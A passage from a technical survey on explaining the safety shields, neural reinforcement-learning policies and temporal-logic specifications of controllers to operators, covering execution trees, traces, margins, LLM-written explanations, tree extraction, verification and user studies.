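If the operator asks why a particular action was blocked, the computer builds an execution tree. To do this, it assumes the machine takes the blocked action and then only the safest actions. It collects the most likely paths to a violation until their total probability exceeds ε. Paths that begin the same way share a branch.

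Rieder and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed, and gets three answers:

1. The category tree shows that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. The action tree shows that the shield allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. Above 5 metres, it would also allow the vehicle to keep its speed.
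3. The execution tree shows that keeping the speed would take the vehicle to position 5. From there, even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

When the environment is random, the execution tree can understate the risk of an action. In a grid world called Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and each move has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction. For one blocked move north, the execution tree contains unsafe paths with a total probability of 0.08, just above the threshold ε of 0.075. The algorithm stops as soon as it has enough evidence to block the move, so the real risk is at least 0.08 and may be much higher.

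In the example of the cart on the slippery floor, the execution tree can show much less than the full risk. Suppose ε is 5% and the shield blocks holding at d = 7 and speed 3. The tree could consist of a single path in which the cart holds, the first attempt to brake fails, and the cart hits the wall although the second attempt works. This path has a probability of 9%, but the full risk of holding is 27.1%. The computer has already calculated the full risk to build the shield, so a display could show it beside the tree.

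### Are smaller trees easier to understand?

The table compares the size of each shield with the number of nodes in the trees. The shields keep a car at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the highway tasks and a taxiing plane near the centreline in the aircraft tasks.

| Task | Shield entries | Single tree | Category tree | Action tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
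| Two lanes, changing speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, changing speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 | 39 and 37 | 21 and 33 | 6 and 5 |

The hierarchy helps most on the three-lane highway with changing speed. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for that task, with just under 70 nodes in the category tree and 36 in the average action tree. With fixed speeds, the category tree is about as large as a single tree for the whole shield, so splitting the explanation gains almost nothing. Average sizes can also mislead, because on the two-lane highway with changing speed, one action tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. For an operator who needs that tree, it and the category tree total 90 nodes, not many fewer than the 113 in the single tree.

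Node counts are also a poor measure of how much an operator has to read, because each state follows only one path through a tree. If the trees for the largest task were balanced, an operator would read eight or nine tests in the single tree, and about as many in the category tree and an action tree together. Splitting the explanation would still help someone who wants to understand the whole shield, and it lets an operator stop after the category tree.

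Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size. They ran no user study, so nobody knows whether operators understand these trees or make better decisions with them. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) points out that comprehensibility also depends on how complex each test in the tree is.

The complexity of the tests matters because the small trees depend on tests that the user supplies, such as tests on the distance to the nearest hole or the distance left before a car must react. A category tree for the cart can have 17 nodes if its tests only compare d or v with a fixed number. An engineer can reduce this to seven by adding two tests, which check whether the cart could still stop if it accelerated now and whether it could still stop if it braked now. But each added test involves a calculation that the tree doesn't show, and the engineer has to know which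 calculations matter. For the largest highway task, Rieder and colleagues report that a test for a few special cases would shrink the category tree drastically but require more detailed knowledge of the domain.

Another way to shrink a tree is to let it be slightly wrong, as Kinská and colleagues do for controllers. In their example, a robot on a slippery hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. An exact tree for its controller had 33 nodes, and a tree that lowers the probability of success by at most 0.001 had five. The smaller tree works because mistakes in rarely visited states hardly affect the probability of success. This approach suits shields less well, because an operator may need an explanation in one of those rare states. The category tree avoids this problem by classifying every state in the model exactly.

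An explanation computed from a world model can be wrong about the real environment because it repeats the model's errors, so it may present a dangerous action as safe. During shielded training on the largest highway task, a few crashes occurred because the world model was not fully accurate.

Explanations also have to arrive in time. Building an action tree for this task on a laptop took up to 3.6 seconds on average, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels 90 metres. Engineers could avoid the delay by building the action trees in advance, one for each critical or dangerous leaf of the category tree.

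### Traces, nearest states and margins

An operator may not need a tree at all. At d = 5 and v = 2, the cart's shield blocks acceleration, and a display could give the reason in several shorter forms:

| Form | What the operator would see |
|---|---|
| Counterexample trace | Accelerating leads to d = 2 at speed 3. Braking then leads to d = 0. |
| Nearest allowed state | The shield would allow acceleration at speed 1, or at d = 7. |
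| Margin | Spare cells after braking: 3. After holding: 1. After accelerating: −2. |

A counterexample trace follows one run from the blocked action to the violation. The best evidence on whether people understand such traces comes from engineers at the design stage, not from operators. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) tested 13 engineers at Bosch. The engineers first saw a model checker's raw output for an airbag system, and then an explained trace for a power steering system. The explanation named the conflicting requirements, highlighted the faulty state and gave the value the engineers should have expected there.

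Six of the 13 engineers found the raw output easy to understand, and 12 found the explained trace easy. Four identified all the faulty requirements from the raw output, and nine did so from the explained trace. The explained trace was for a harder system, which makes the improvement more impressive, but the engineers saw it second, after some practice. The study had no control group, so it can't separate these effects.

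A trace can also make harm look certain when it is only possible. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) explains that a shield blocks an action because it could no longer guarantee safety if the action went ahead. For example, the hot-water tank's shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres in case nobody uses water. If an operator overrides the block while someone is running a bath, the tank will probably not reach its limit, and the operator may conclude that the shield was wrong. The display should therefore mark which events in the trace are worst-case assumptions.

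The operator can see what would have to change from the nearest state in which the action would have been allowed. In the braking example, one such explanation is that the vehicle could keep its speed at distances above 5 metres. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this type, in which a different state would have led to a different action, as one of several types of counterfactual explanation.

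However, the designer must define "nearest". For the cart, this means deciding whether one unit of speed counts for more or less than two cells of distance. The nearest state may also be unreachable. The cart can slow down to speed 1, but it can't move away from the wall, so telling the operator that the cart should be at d = 7 is not useful. This form of explanation also doesn't show why the boundary lies where it does.

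After the run, a reviewer may find it more useful to ask which earlier action should have been different. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) presents a way to find the fewest changes to past actions that would have produced a good enough outcome, even in the worst case consistent with the uncertainty. Suppose the cart reached d = 5 and v = 2 by accelerating from d = 7 and v = 1. If it had held its speed instead, it would be at d = 6 and v = 1, where the shield allows acceleration.

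Sometimes no change of state or action would help, because the rules contradict each other. If a designer requires the cart never to stop and never to hit the wall, no shield can enforce both rules. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) generate explanations of such conflicts in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*. These explanations are for the designer rather than the operator, because the shield can't be built while the rules conflict.

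An operator can read a margin more quickly than a trace, and the value of a barrier function can serve as that margin. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) points out that one must also monitor how this value changes. For example, the cart keeps its three spare cells if it brakes, but a single acceleration uses up more than three. If there are several constraints, the display needs a margin for each, because an aircraft can be close to the centreline while its heading will soon take it too far away.

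Margins are also useful for explaining a safety filter's corrections. When a filter slows a robot near a wall from 3 metres per second to 2, the display could show both speeds and mark the wall as the limiting constraint.

But a margin is only as accurate as the measurements used to compute it. *Physical AI* notes that a safety filter needs fresh state estimates with justified bounds on their uncertainty. If the cart's sensor can read one cell too high, a displayed margin of one cell may be zero. A display that shows only the number leaves out this possible error and doesn't show how an accident would happen.

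### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn any of this evidence into sentences. The review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes Moreira and Campos's proposal for a chatbot that would explain counterexamples to designers with no training in verification.

In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) used a model checker to find the actions of a simulated cleaning robot that led directly to a violation. GPT-4 Turbo then explained what had gone wrong in each case and suggested another action, and the model checker tested the policy again with those changes. The probability of running out of energy fell from 60.3% to 40.6%. It fell to 26.5% when the prompt included a description of the environment written for this problem, so the result depended heavily on the prompt.

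The researchers judged about three-quarters of 44 explanations to be correct, but acknowledge that this judgement may be subjective. Their method also covers only the last step before a violation. If the cart is at d = 1 with speed 2, no action can prevent a violation, and an explanation of that step would leave out the earlier mistake.

A fluent explanation can contain errors that an operator won't notice. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a test for such errors. One model turns a machine-readable proof or counterexample into text. A second model, given only this text, tries to reconstruct the proof or counterexample, and a program compares the result with the original. The 420 test cases came from financial compliance, not from control.

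The best of 16 pairings of general language models passed on 76.1% of the cases. Their typical errors were misspelling a state's name, leaving states out of a long list, or giving a state the wrong role. A much smaller model trained for the task passed on 90.0%, but it could use the check to choose among 37 versions of each text, which the general models could not do. With one fixed setting, it passed on only 61.7%. Newer language models have appeared since the test. The result therefore supports checking the text more than using either type of model.

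The second model used in the check can also make mistakes. It failed on 3.6% of the reference texts, even though they were correct. The pass mark depends only on false facts, so a text can pass while leaving out something important. For simple shields, a fixed template may be enough. The cart's display could always show how many cells the cart would need to stop and how many it would have. If the cart accelerates at d = 5 and v = 2, these numbers are 3 and 2. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that templates are faithful by construction, but someone has to write a new one for each kind of evidence.

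### Why did the policy propose the action?

None of these methods explains why the policy proposed the blocked action. The trees, traces and margins come from the world model and the specification, so they would be the same for any shielded policy. Rieder and colleagues say their method explains why actions are critical for safety rather than explaining the policy's full intent.

The right response to a blocked action depends on why the policy proposed it. Suppose the cart's policy proposes to accelerate at d = 5 and v = 2, and the shield blocks it. The operator would see the same explanation for any of three causes. The policy may have learned that speed earns reward, in which case the shield is working as intended and the operator need not act. It may never have learned to brake because a shield always corrected it during training, in which case engineers must not remove the shield. Or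 the policy's camera may overestimate the distance to the wall while the shield uses a separate distance sensor, in which case the operator should stop the cart and check the camera.

If the shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions, the operator may not even be able to tell whether the shield made a difference. When the cart holds its speed, the shield may have left acceleration off the list, or the policy may have preferred to hold. Showing the operator the list helps only partly, because if acceleration is missing, the operator still doesn't know whether the policy would have chosen it. If acceleration is on the list, the reason for holding lies entirely in the policy's network.

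## Can the neural policy itself be explained in terms of its constraints?

If the cart is free to accelerate but holds its speed, its policy may have learned that going faster would leave too little room to stop before the wall. Or holding its speed may have earned more reward in training for reasons unrelated to the wall. An operator who could tell which was true would know whether to expect the same caution in a new setting. Some researchers study a trained network's behaviour from outside to find out. Others replace the network with a policy that people can read, or build the constraints into the policy's structure.

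### Describing the network from outside

A saliency map highlights the inputs that most influenced a decision. For the cart, it might highlight the distance to the wall more strongly than the speed. But a cart that slows down to avoid the wall and a cart that speeds up to reach it sooner both depend on that distance, so the map doesn't show whether the constraint affected the decision.

Reward decomposition comes closer to explaining a policy in terms of its constraints. Many policies choose the action with the highest Q-value, which is the total reward expected after taking that action. If the reward is a sum of several parts, engineers can split the Q-value in the same way. Suppose accelerating has a Q-value of 50, made up of 90 for progress and −40 for crashes, while holding has 70, made up of 80 and −10. The policy holds because accelerating would gain 10 in progress and lose 30 in crash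 penalties. This explanation works only if the constraint is part of the reward. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *xSRL* that safety often has its own objective, or even its own policy, which reward decomposition was not designed to explain.

Rule summaries describe the policy as a whole. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) trained a network to cross a small grid containing lava. They recorded 1,500 test episodes and fitted short rules that predict the agent's next action from the squares in front of it. The rules predicted with 80% accuracy whether the agent would turn or move forward. One rule, "turn if there is lava ahead", matched the agent's action 99% of the time. The other 1% were steps into the lava, since the agent's only alternative to turning was moving forward. An operator who treated the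 rule as a guarantee would miss these violations of the constraint.

A summary can also be too coarse to replace the policy it describes. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) reduced a policy for a Mario game to ten rules. The rules described the policy's behaviour at a high level, but an agent that followed them did not earn high returns.

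### Two critics and a graph

The method xSRL describes risk directly. Engineers record runs of a finished policy and use them to train two critics, one for reward and one for safety cost, like those in Lagrangian training. They don't need to look inside the policy's network. For each state and action, the risk critic estimates the discounted safety cost still to come if the policy chooses every later action. A shield's risk calculation instead assumes that the safest actions follow. Suppose the cart's policy always accelerates. At d = 10 on a dry floor, a shield would calculate no risk in accelerating from rest, because the cart could still brake later. An accurate critic would give a high risk, because under this policy the cart never will brake. The critic therefore shows risk from the policy's own later actions, which explanations of the shield cannot. Its value is not quite a probability,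 because later costs are discounted. If a crash costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, a certain crash ten steps away counts as only 0.60.

xSRL shows these values on a graph, which Shefin and colleagues build with CAPS, an earlier method of theirs. CAPS groups similar states into nodes and labels each node in English, using statements that the user supplies, such as "close to the wall". Arrows show which actions the agent takes and how likely each is to lead to another node. xSRL adds the critics' average values for each node. Some agents have a separate safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk is too high, and for these, a label on each arrow shows whether the action was mainly a "task decision" or a "safety decision".

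A node's average risk can understate the danger in some of its states. Suppose a node labelled "close and fast" contains the cart's states d = 3 and d = 4 at speed 3, and the policy brakes in both. The cart is certain to crash from d = 3 but stops safely from d = 4, so the node's average risk would be about 0.5, which is wrong for both states.

Shefin and colleagues measured fidelity, or how closely the explanation matches the agent's behavior, over about 2,000 steps of a simulated navigation task. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table gives the share of actions the graph predicted correctly, the share of steps for which it identified the right policy (task or safety), and the normalized error in its risk and reward values.

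| Agent | Actions | Task or safety policy | Risk error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | – | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Unmodified, under attack | 42.8% | – | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Separate safety policy (AdvExRL) | 34.3% | 59.2% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Separate safety policy (RRL-MF) | 31.7% | 94.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Reward and safety trained jointly (SQRL) | 32.4% | – | 62.8% | 25.6% |

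In the attack, an adversary forced the agent to take harmful actions. For the three agents with a safety mechanism, the graph predicted the wrong action about two-thirds of the time. The 94.7% is less impressive because RRL-MF's task policy made most of the decisions, so a graph that always predicted "task" would also have scored well. The paper's introduction gives a risk error below 33.5%, but only one of the five agents in its table has an error that low.

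With errors this large, an operator can't use the display to decide whether an action's risk is below a limit such as 5%. If the percentages refer to the full range of risk values, even two actions rated 0.3 and 0.6 could be in the wrong order. Developers can still use the display to choose which situations to test first, since the test will correct a misleading estimate. Shefin and colleagues did this when they attacked the unmodified agent in the nodes with the highest estimated risk, and an attack rate of 50% reduced its safety by about 72%. An equal number of attacks in randomly chosen nodes would show how much the risk estimates contributed to this reduction.

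### Did people understand the agent better?

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people, some from among their university's students and the rest through an online platform. Each person saw one of three explanations: the critics' values at single moments, the plain CAPS graph, or the xSRL graph. After watching videos of the agent, they answered three questions about what it would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They did this for an unprotected agent under attack and for one with a safety mechanism.

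| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' values only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Plain graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Ninety people saw each explanation, so xSRL's lead over the plain graph on protected agents comes to ten answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. xSRL had no lead on unprotected agents, where an operator most needs to understand the risk. The paper gives the plain graph's average on protected agents as 73.7%, but its breakdown by agent implies 64.5%, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

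Participants also had to say which of two agents was safer. On average, 84% of those with the plain graph chose correctly, compared with 81% of those with the xSRL graph and 70% of those who saw only the critics' values. The graph seems to have helped, but there is little sign that adding risk values to it helped further.

### Replacing the network with a tree

A decision tree that chooses the actions itself needs no separate description. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to copy a network:

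1. Run the network and record the states it visits and its action in each.
2. Draw a sample of these states, favouring those where a wrong action would be costly, and train a tree on them.
3. Run the tree, record the states it visits, and add them to the data with the action the network would have taken in each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree that performs best.

In step 2, a state's weight is the value of its best action minus the value of its worst. With the cart at d = 4 and speed 3, braking might be worth 90 and accelerating −50, for a weight of 140. Far from the wall, the actions might be worth 74 and 70, for a weight of 4. The tree therefore learns first to brake in the states where braking matters. Step 3 helps because a tree that makes a small mistake can reach states that the network never visits, and without this step it would have no examples to follow there.

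This weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, while a method without the weighting needed 7,967. A single test with two outcomes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart.

Trees are also easier to verify. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in trial games, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

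A tree that a computer can verify may still be too large for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people cannot explain an action by working through a deep VIPER tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so some of their size is avoidable.

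### What a proof about the tree covers

The original network for simplified Pong did not have the flaw that the solver found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues add that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other flaws. A proof about the tree applies to the machine only if the tree controls it.

This is true even when the tree and the network agree closely. Suppose a tree for the cart brakes at speed 3 whenever d is 6 or less, and the network acts the same except that it holds at speed 3 and d = 6. They agree in 39 of the 40 states, or 97.5%. The tree is safe on the dry floor, but every run in which the network reaches that state ends in a crash.

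Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to bound the difference. They trained trees to copy the networks of five simulated drones, and the trees matched 97.9% of the networks' actions. A model checker put the probability of a collision at 0.3% for the trees, against a limit of 1%. For the networks, they proved that

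P(collision with networks) ≤ P(collision with trees) + H · ε

where H is the number of steps and ε is the share of actions on which tree and network disagree. With 200 steps and ε = 0.021, the right side is about 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. For it to add at most one percentage point, the trees would have to match 99.995% of the actions.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is good evidence, but it comes from testing, and the same simulations could have been run without the trees. The trees do help with inspection. Each has about 1,800 tests, but an engineer can extract parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. Even for the trees, the 0.3% is not a strict upper bound, because the model estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from sample runs.

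Engineers can avoid the problem by running the tree itself and improving it until it passes verification. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) first checked six tree-based policies for the pole-balancing task, three of them from VIPER. All six had near-perfect scores, but none was proved safe for 200 steps. One of the VIPER trees did fail from 12 of 100 million random starting states, failures so rare that a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss them. All six were proved safe for the first ten steps, which is as far as Bastani and colleagues' proof for this task had gone.

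When verification fails, VESPA traces the violating states back to earlier ones and starts half of the new training episodes there. On the pole-balancing task, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. The verifier could not prove any tree safe for 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. VESPA did better on a task where a car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. In 53 of 60 training runs, it produced a tree that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start, compared with 46 runs for the same procedure without the traced-back states.

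### Building the constraints into the policy

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, keep the neural network but add one readable step after it for each constraint. The network proposes an action, which can be any number, and each step squeezes it into the range that one constraint allows. These steps form a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible functions, and their reversibility lets the training algorithm calculate how likely each final action is.

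Suppose a robot may move at most 2 metres in either direction. The function 2 × tanh(u/2) turns a proposal u of 3 metres into 1.81 and a proposal of 1 metre into 0.92. A safety filter that makes the smallest change needed to meet the limit would leave the 1-metre proposal unchanged, while the squeezing step changes both. But the policy trains with this step in place, so it can learn to compensate by proposing slightly larger moves.

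In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach targets while avoiding obstacles and keeping its battery above 20%. The battery step pulled the robot's movements towards a charging station when the charge was low. The obstacle step then kept it from hitting anything. An operator could view the action before and after each step and see which constraint had changed it. Over three training runs, the robot learned as quickly as one without constraints and almost never violated its own. Robots trained with a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier often violated the constraints at first.

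The order of the steps matters because a later step can break a constraint that an earlier one satisfied. Suppose the battery step requires a move of at least 1 metre and outputs a move of exactly 1 metre. The obstacle step above would shorten it to 0.92 metres, which breaks the battery constraint, although any move between 1 and 2 metres would have satisfied both constraints. Only the last step's constraint is certain to hold, so Rietz and colleagues put the most important one last.

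This method also requires engineers to know the range of allowed actions in every state, and that range must be convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents. For the cart, the range would have to account for the stopping distance, as the shield's range does. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the first proposal still comes from a black box, so the operator can't see why the network made it.

Another approach is to train policies to do what users expect, so that less needs explaining. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) score each action by how well it matches those expectations and maximise the total score, subject to a minimum task reward and a maximum expected safety cost. They extend CPO, the trust-region method, to handle both limits.

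In one simulation, the user believed some boxes were fragile but did not know certain areas were hazardous. A policy trained only on the user's expectations avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards, while the new method avoided both. In another test, a real robot arm had to pass a cup to someone who expected the cup to be placed nearby. Placing it there directly would have knocked over a glass, so the robot gently pushed the glass aside first.

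As with CPO, individual runs can still violate the safety limit. The experiments also used assumed expectation scores instead of measuring what people expected. The user in the simulation did not know about the hazards, so the detour round them would still be a surprise. Operators will find such a policy hardest to predict, and will most need an explanation, when a constraint they don't know about changes its behaviour.

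### Explanations with a proof behind them

A verifier can prove which inputs were enough to determine a decision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of inputs that, when held at their current values, guarantees the same decision for any values of the other inputs within a given range. The explanation is minimal if removing any input would break this guarantee.

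Suppose the cart brakes if someone has pressed a stop button, or if its speed is 3 and d is 6 or less. It is now at d = 5 and speed 3, and the button is pressed. The usual procedure starts with all three inputs and tries to remove them one at a time:

1. Without the button, distance and speed still guarantee braking, so the button goes.
2. Without the distance, the cart might be at d = 9 and hold its speed, so the distance stays.
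3. Without the speed, the cart might be moving slowly and hold its speed, so the speed stays.

The resulting explanation, distance and speed, is minimal but not the smallest possible. The button alone is also sufficient, and the procedure would have found it if it had tried removing distance first. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes minimal explanations from those that are also the smallest possible. An operator who sees only one of the cart's two explanations may not realise that it had two independent reasons to brake.

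The procedure needs one verification query per input, which means five for an ACAS Xu network and 3,072 for the small images mentioned earlier. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes that these queries are closely related because they differ only in which inputs are fixed. Finding the smallest explanation is much harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the exact problem as intractable for general networks because it combines a search over sets of inputs with a hard verification problem for each set.

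These explanations can expose a policy that ignores its constraint, though they do not show that a decision was right. If the cart accelerates and a sufficient explanation leaves out the distance, the policy would have accelerated at every distance in the range the verifier checked. If that range includes d = 1, the policy is unsafe.

Other researchers look at the network's neurons. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) studies a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. A model checker followed the network's decisions through every relevant state and proved that the taxi would always complete two jobs. This proof applies to the network itself rather than to a tree extracted from it, but the method works only when the model has few enough states.

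They then recorded how strongly each neuron responded in the 206 states involved, and linked neurons whose responses rose and fell together. They used PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, to identify the neurons with the strongest links to other important neurons. The highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When the researchers cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as they would expect if the taxi chose among four destinations at random.

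The model checker's result is exact, but the ranking is based on correlations, which may not reflect what causes the taxi's decisions. Cutting the connections is a better test and shows that the taxi needs at least some of these inputs. To show that the ranking picks out the right ones, the researchers would also have to cut low-ranked inputs and find that the taxi still completes both jobs.

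## Can people judge a controller by reading its formal specification?

An operator who can't follow a policy's network may still be able to read the specification the policy has to meet. Many researchers assume so, because every symbol in a formula has an exact meaning. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), for example, calls signal temporal logic "intuitive". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. Three of the papers cited relevant social science research, and none reported a test with human readers.

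But validating a specification, or judging whether it expresses what people want, is harder than knowing what its symbols mean.

### A formula that allows a crash

Suppose the cart should park beside the wall within ten steps, and a designer writes this formula in signal temporal logic:

G_[0,10](d ≥ 1) ∧ F_[0,10](d ≤ 2)

Here G means "always" and F means "eventually", each within the interval shown, and ∧ means "and". In words, the cart must stay at least one cell from the wall from step 0 to step 10, and must come within two cells of it at some point in that time. The following run satisfies the formula:

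| Step | 0 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Distance | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

The cart meets both conditions by step 10 but hits the wall at step 11 while braking. The formula sets no condition on step 11. Changing the first interval to [0, ∞) would fix this, but a reader who translates every symbol correctly can still miss the problem unless they think of a run like this one.

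Published formulas can be much harder to judge. Siu and colleagues quote one, learned from data, whose first condition is that z stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491. This is easy to put into words, but a reader can't tell from the words whether the system is safe.

### The first experiment

Siu and colleagues, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested 62 adults on a game of capture the flag played on a grid. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal methods groups to recruit experts. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red agents, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification for blue's movements, and chose one of three answers:

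- valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

Participants first learned the rules and notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned more for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

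The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English translations, and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the low scores. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, though all the formulas were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

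Participants were biased towards approving specifications. They approved valid specifications more often than not, but did the same for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Validating this way is dangerous because a specification that allows a thousand good runs and one crash will pass.

Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a specification is correct, even if the reviewer is an expert.

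### Asking people to produce examples

If people approve specifications because they consider too few runs, making them produce runs might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a second study from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. In the game, one blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

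The control group answered directly, while the other two groups first had to draw runs on the grid. They had to draw three runs that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification. Participants in that group could give up on a question after three failed attempts, and the question then counted as wrong.

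| Group | People analysed | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Examples, no feedback | 15 | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 15 | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. The study could still have missed a worthwhile improvement from drawing examples, because with groups this small, a 95% confidence interval for the gap between 62% and 67% runs from about −6 to 16 percentage points. Even so, a reviewer who is wrong a third of the time is not good enough for most safety work.

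The runs that participants drew suggest why the exercise didn't help more. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, so some participants had misread it. But reading it correctly was not enough. For invalid specifications, participants' runs satisfied the specification more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right. Someone who draws three winning runs shows that they understand the rules, but they may then overlook a losing run that the rules also allow.

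One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and ask whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases and testing whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who do this for a living, are better at it.

### Comparing the two averages

Accuracy was 45% in the first experiment and averaged 65% overall in the second, but these scores are not directly comparable. The first experiment offered three answers and the second offered two, so random guessing would score 33% in the first and 50% in the second. Someone who correctly rejected a specification but picked the wrong reason also got no credit in the first experiment, but would have been marked correct in the second.

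If people knew some of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest, they would have known about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. This estimate is rough, because their bias towards "valid" shows that they did not guess evenly.

Other differences also affect the comparison. The second game was simpler, but its specifications were longer (43 to 97 symbols) and used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY for the operators. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up on the task, which probably raised the average. The bias towards approval was not significant in the second experiment, so it may depend on the task or the choice of answers.

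### How far the results apply

Most participants were not specialists, and all had only a short introduction to the task. Only seven people in the second experiment rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5. Neither study recruited people who already knew the system they were judging, such as experienced drone operators. Such people might do better because they know how their machines tend to fail.

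The wording of the specifications may also have made the second task harder than necessary. Hurley and colleagues described every constraint in terms of fixed grid squares, but they point out that a rule such as "eventually reach the goal, and always stay more than two squares from the enemy" would have made the task trivial. Designers may therefore be able to make a specification much easier to judge by writing it in terms of quantities that match its purpose, as the engineers who explained shields did with tests on stopping distance.

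In other ways, the experiments were easier than real validation. The grids were small, the opponents stood still, and "winning" had an exact definition. The researchers needed that definition to mark the answers, but a computer can check a specification against a purpose this exact without a human reader. Human judgement matters most when the purpose is hard to write down, such as "watch out for cyclists".

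### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the logic itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to explain short linear temporal logic formulas in English and to write formulas for English sentences (*Little Tricky Logic*). They began the study after two of them attended a robotics talk that introduced the logic incorrectly without the speaker or the audience noticing. In 2024, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the work to beginners and to experts at a symposium (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). The table shows the share of wrong answers.

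| Group | Explaining a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
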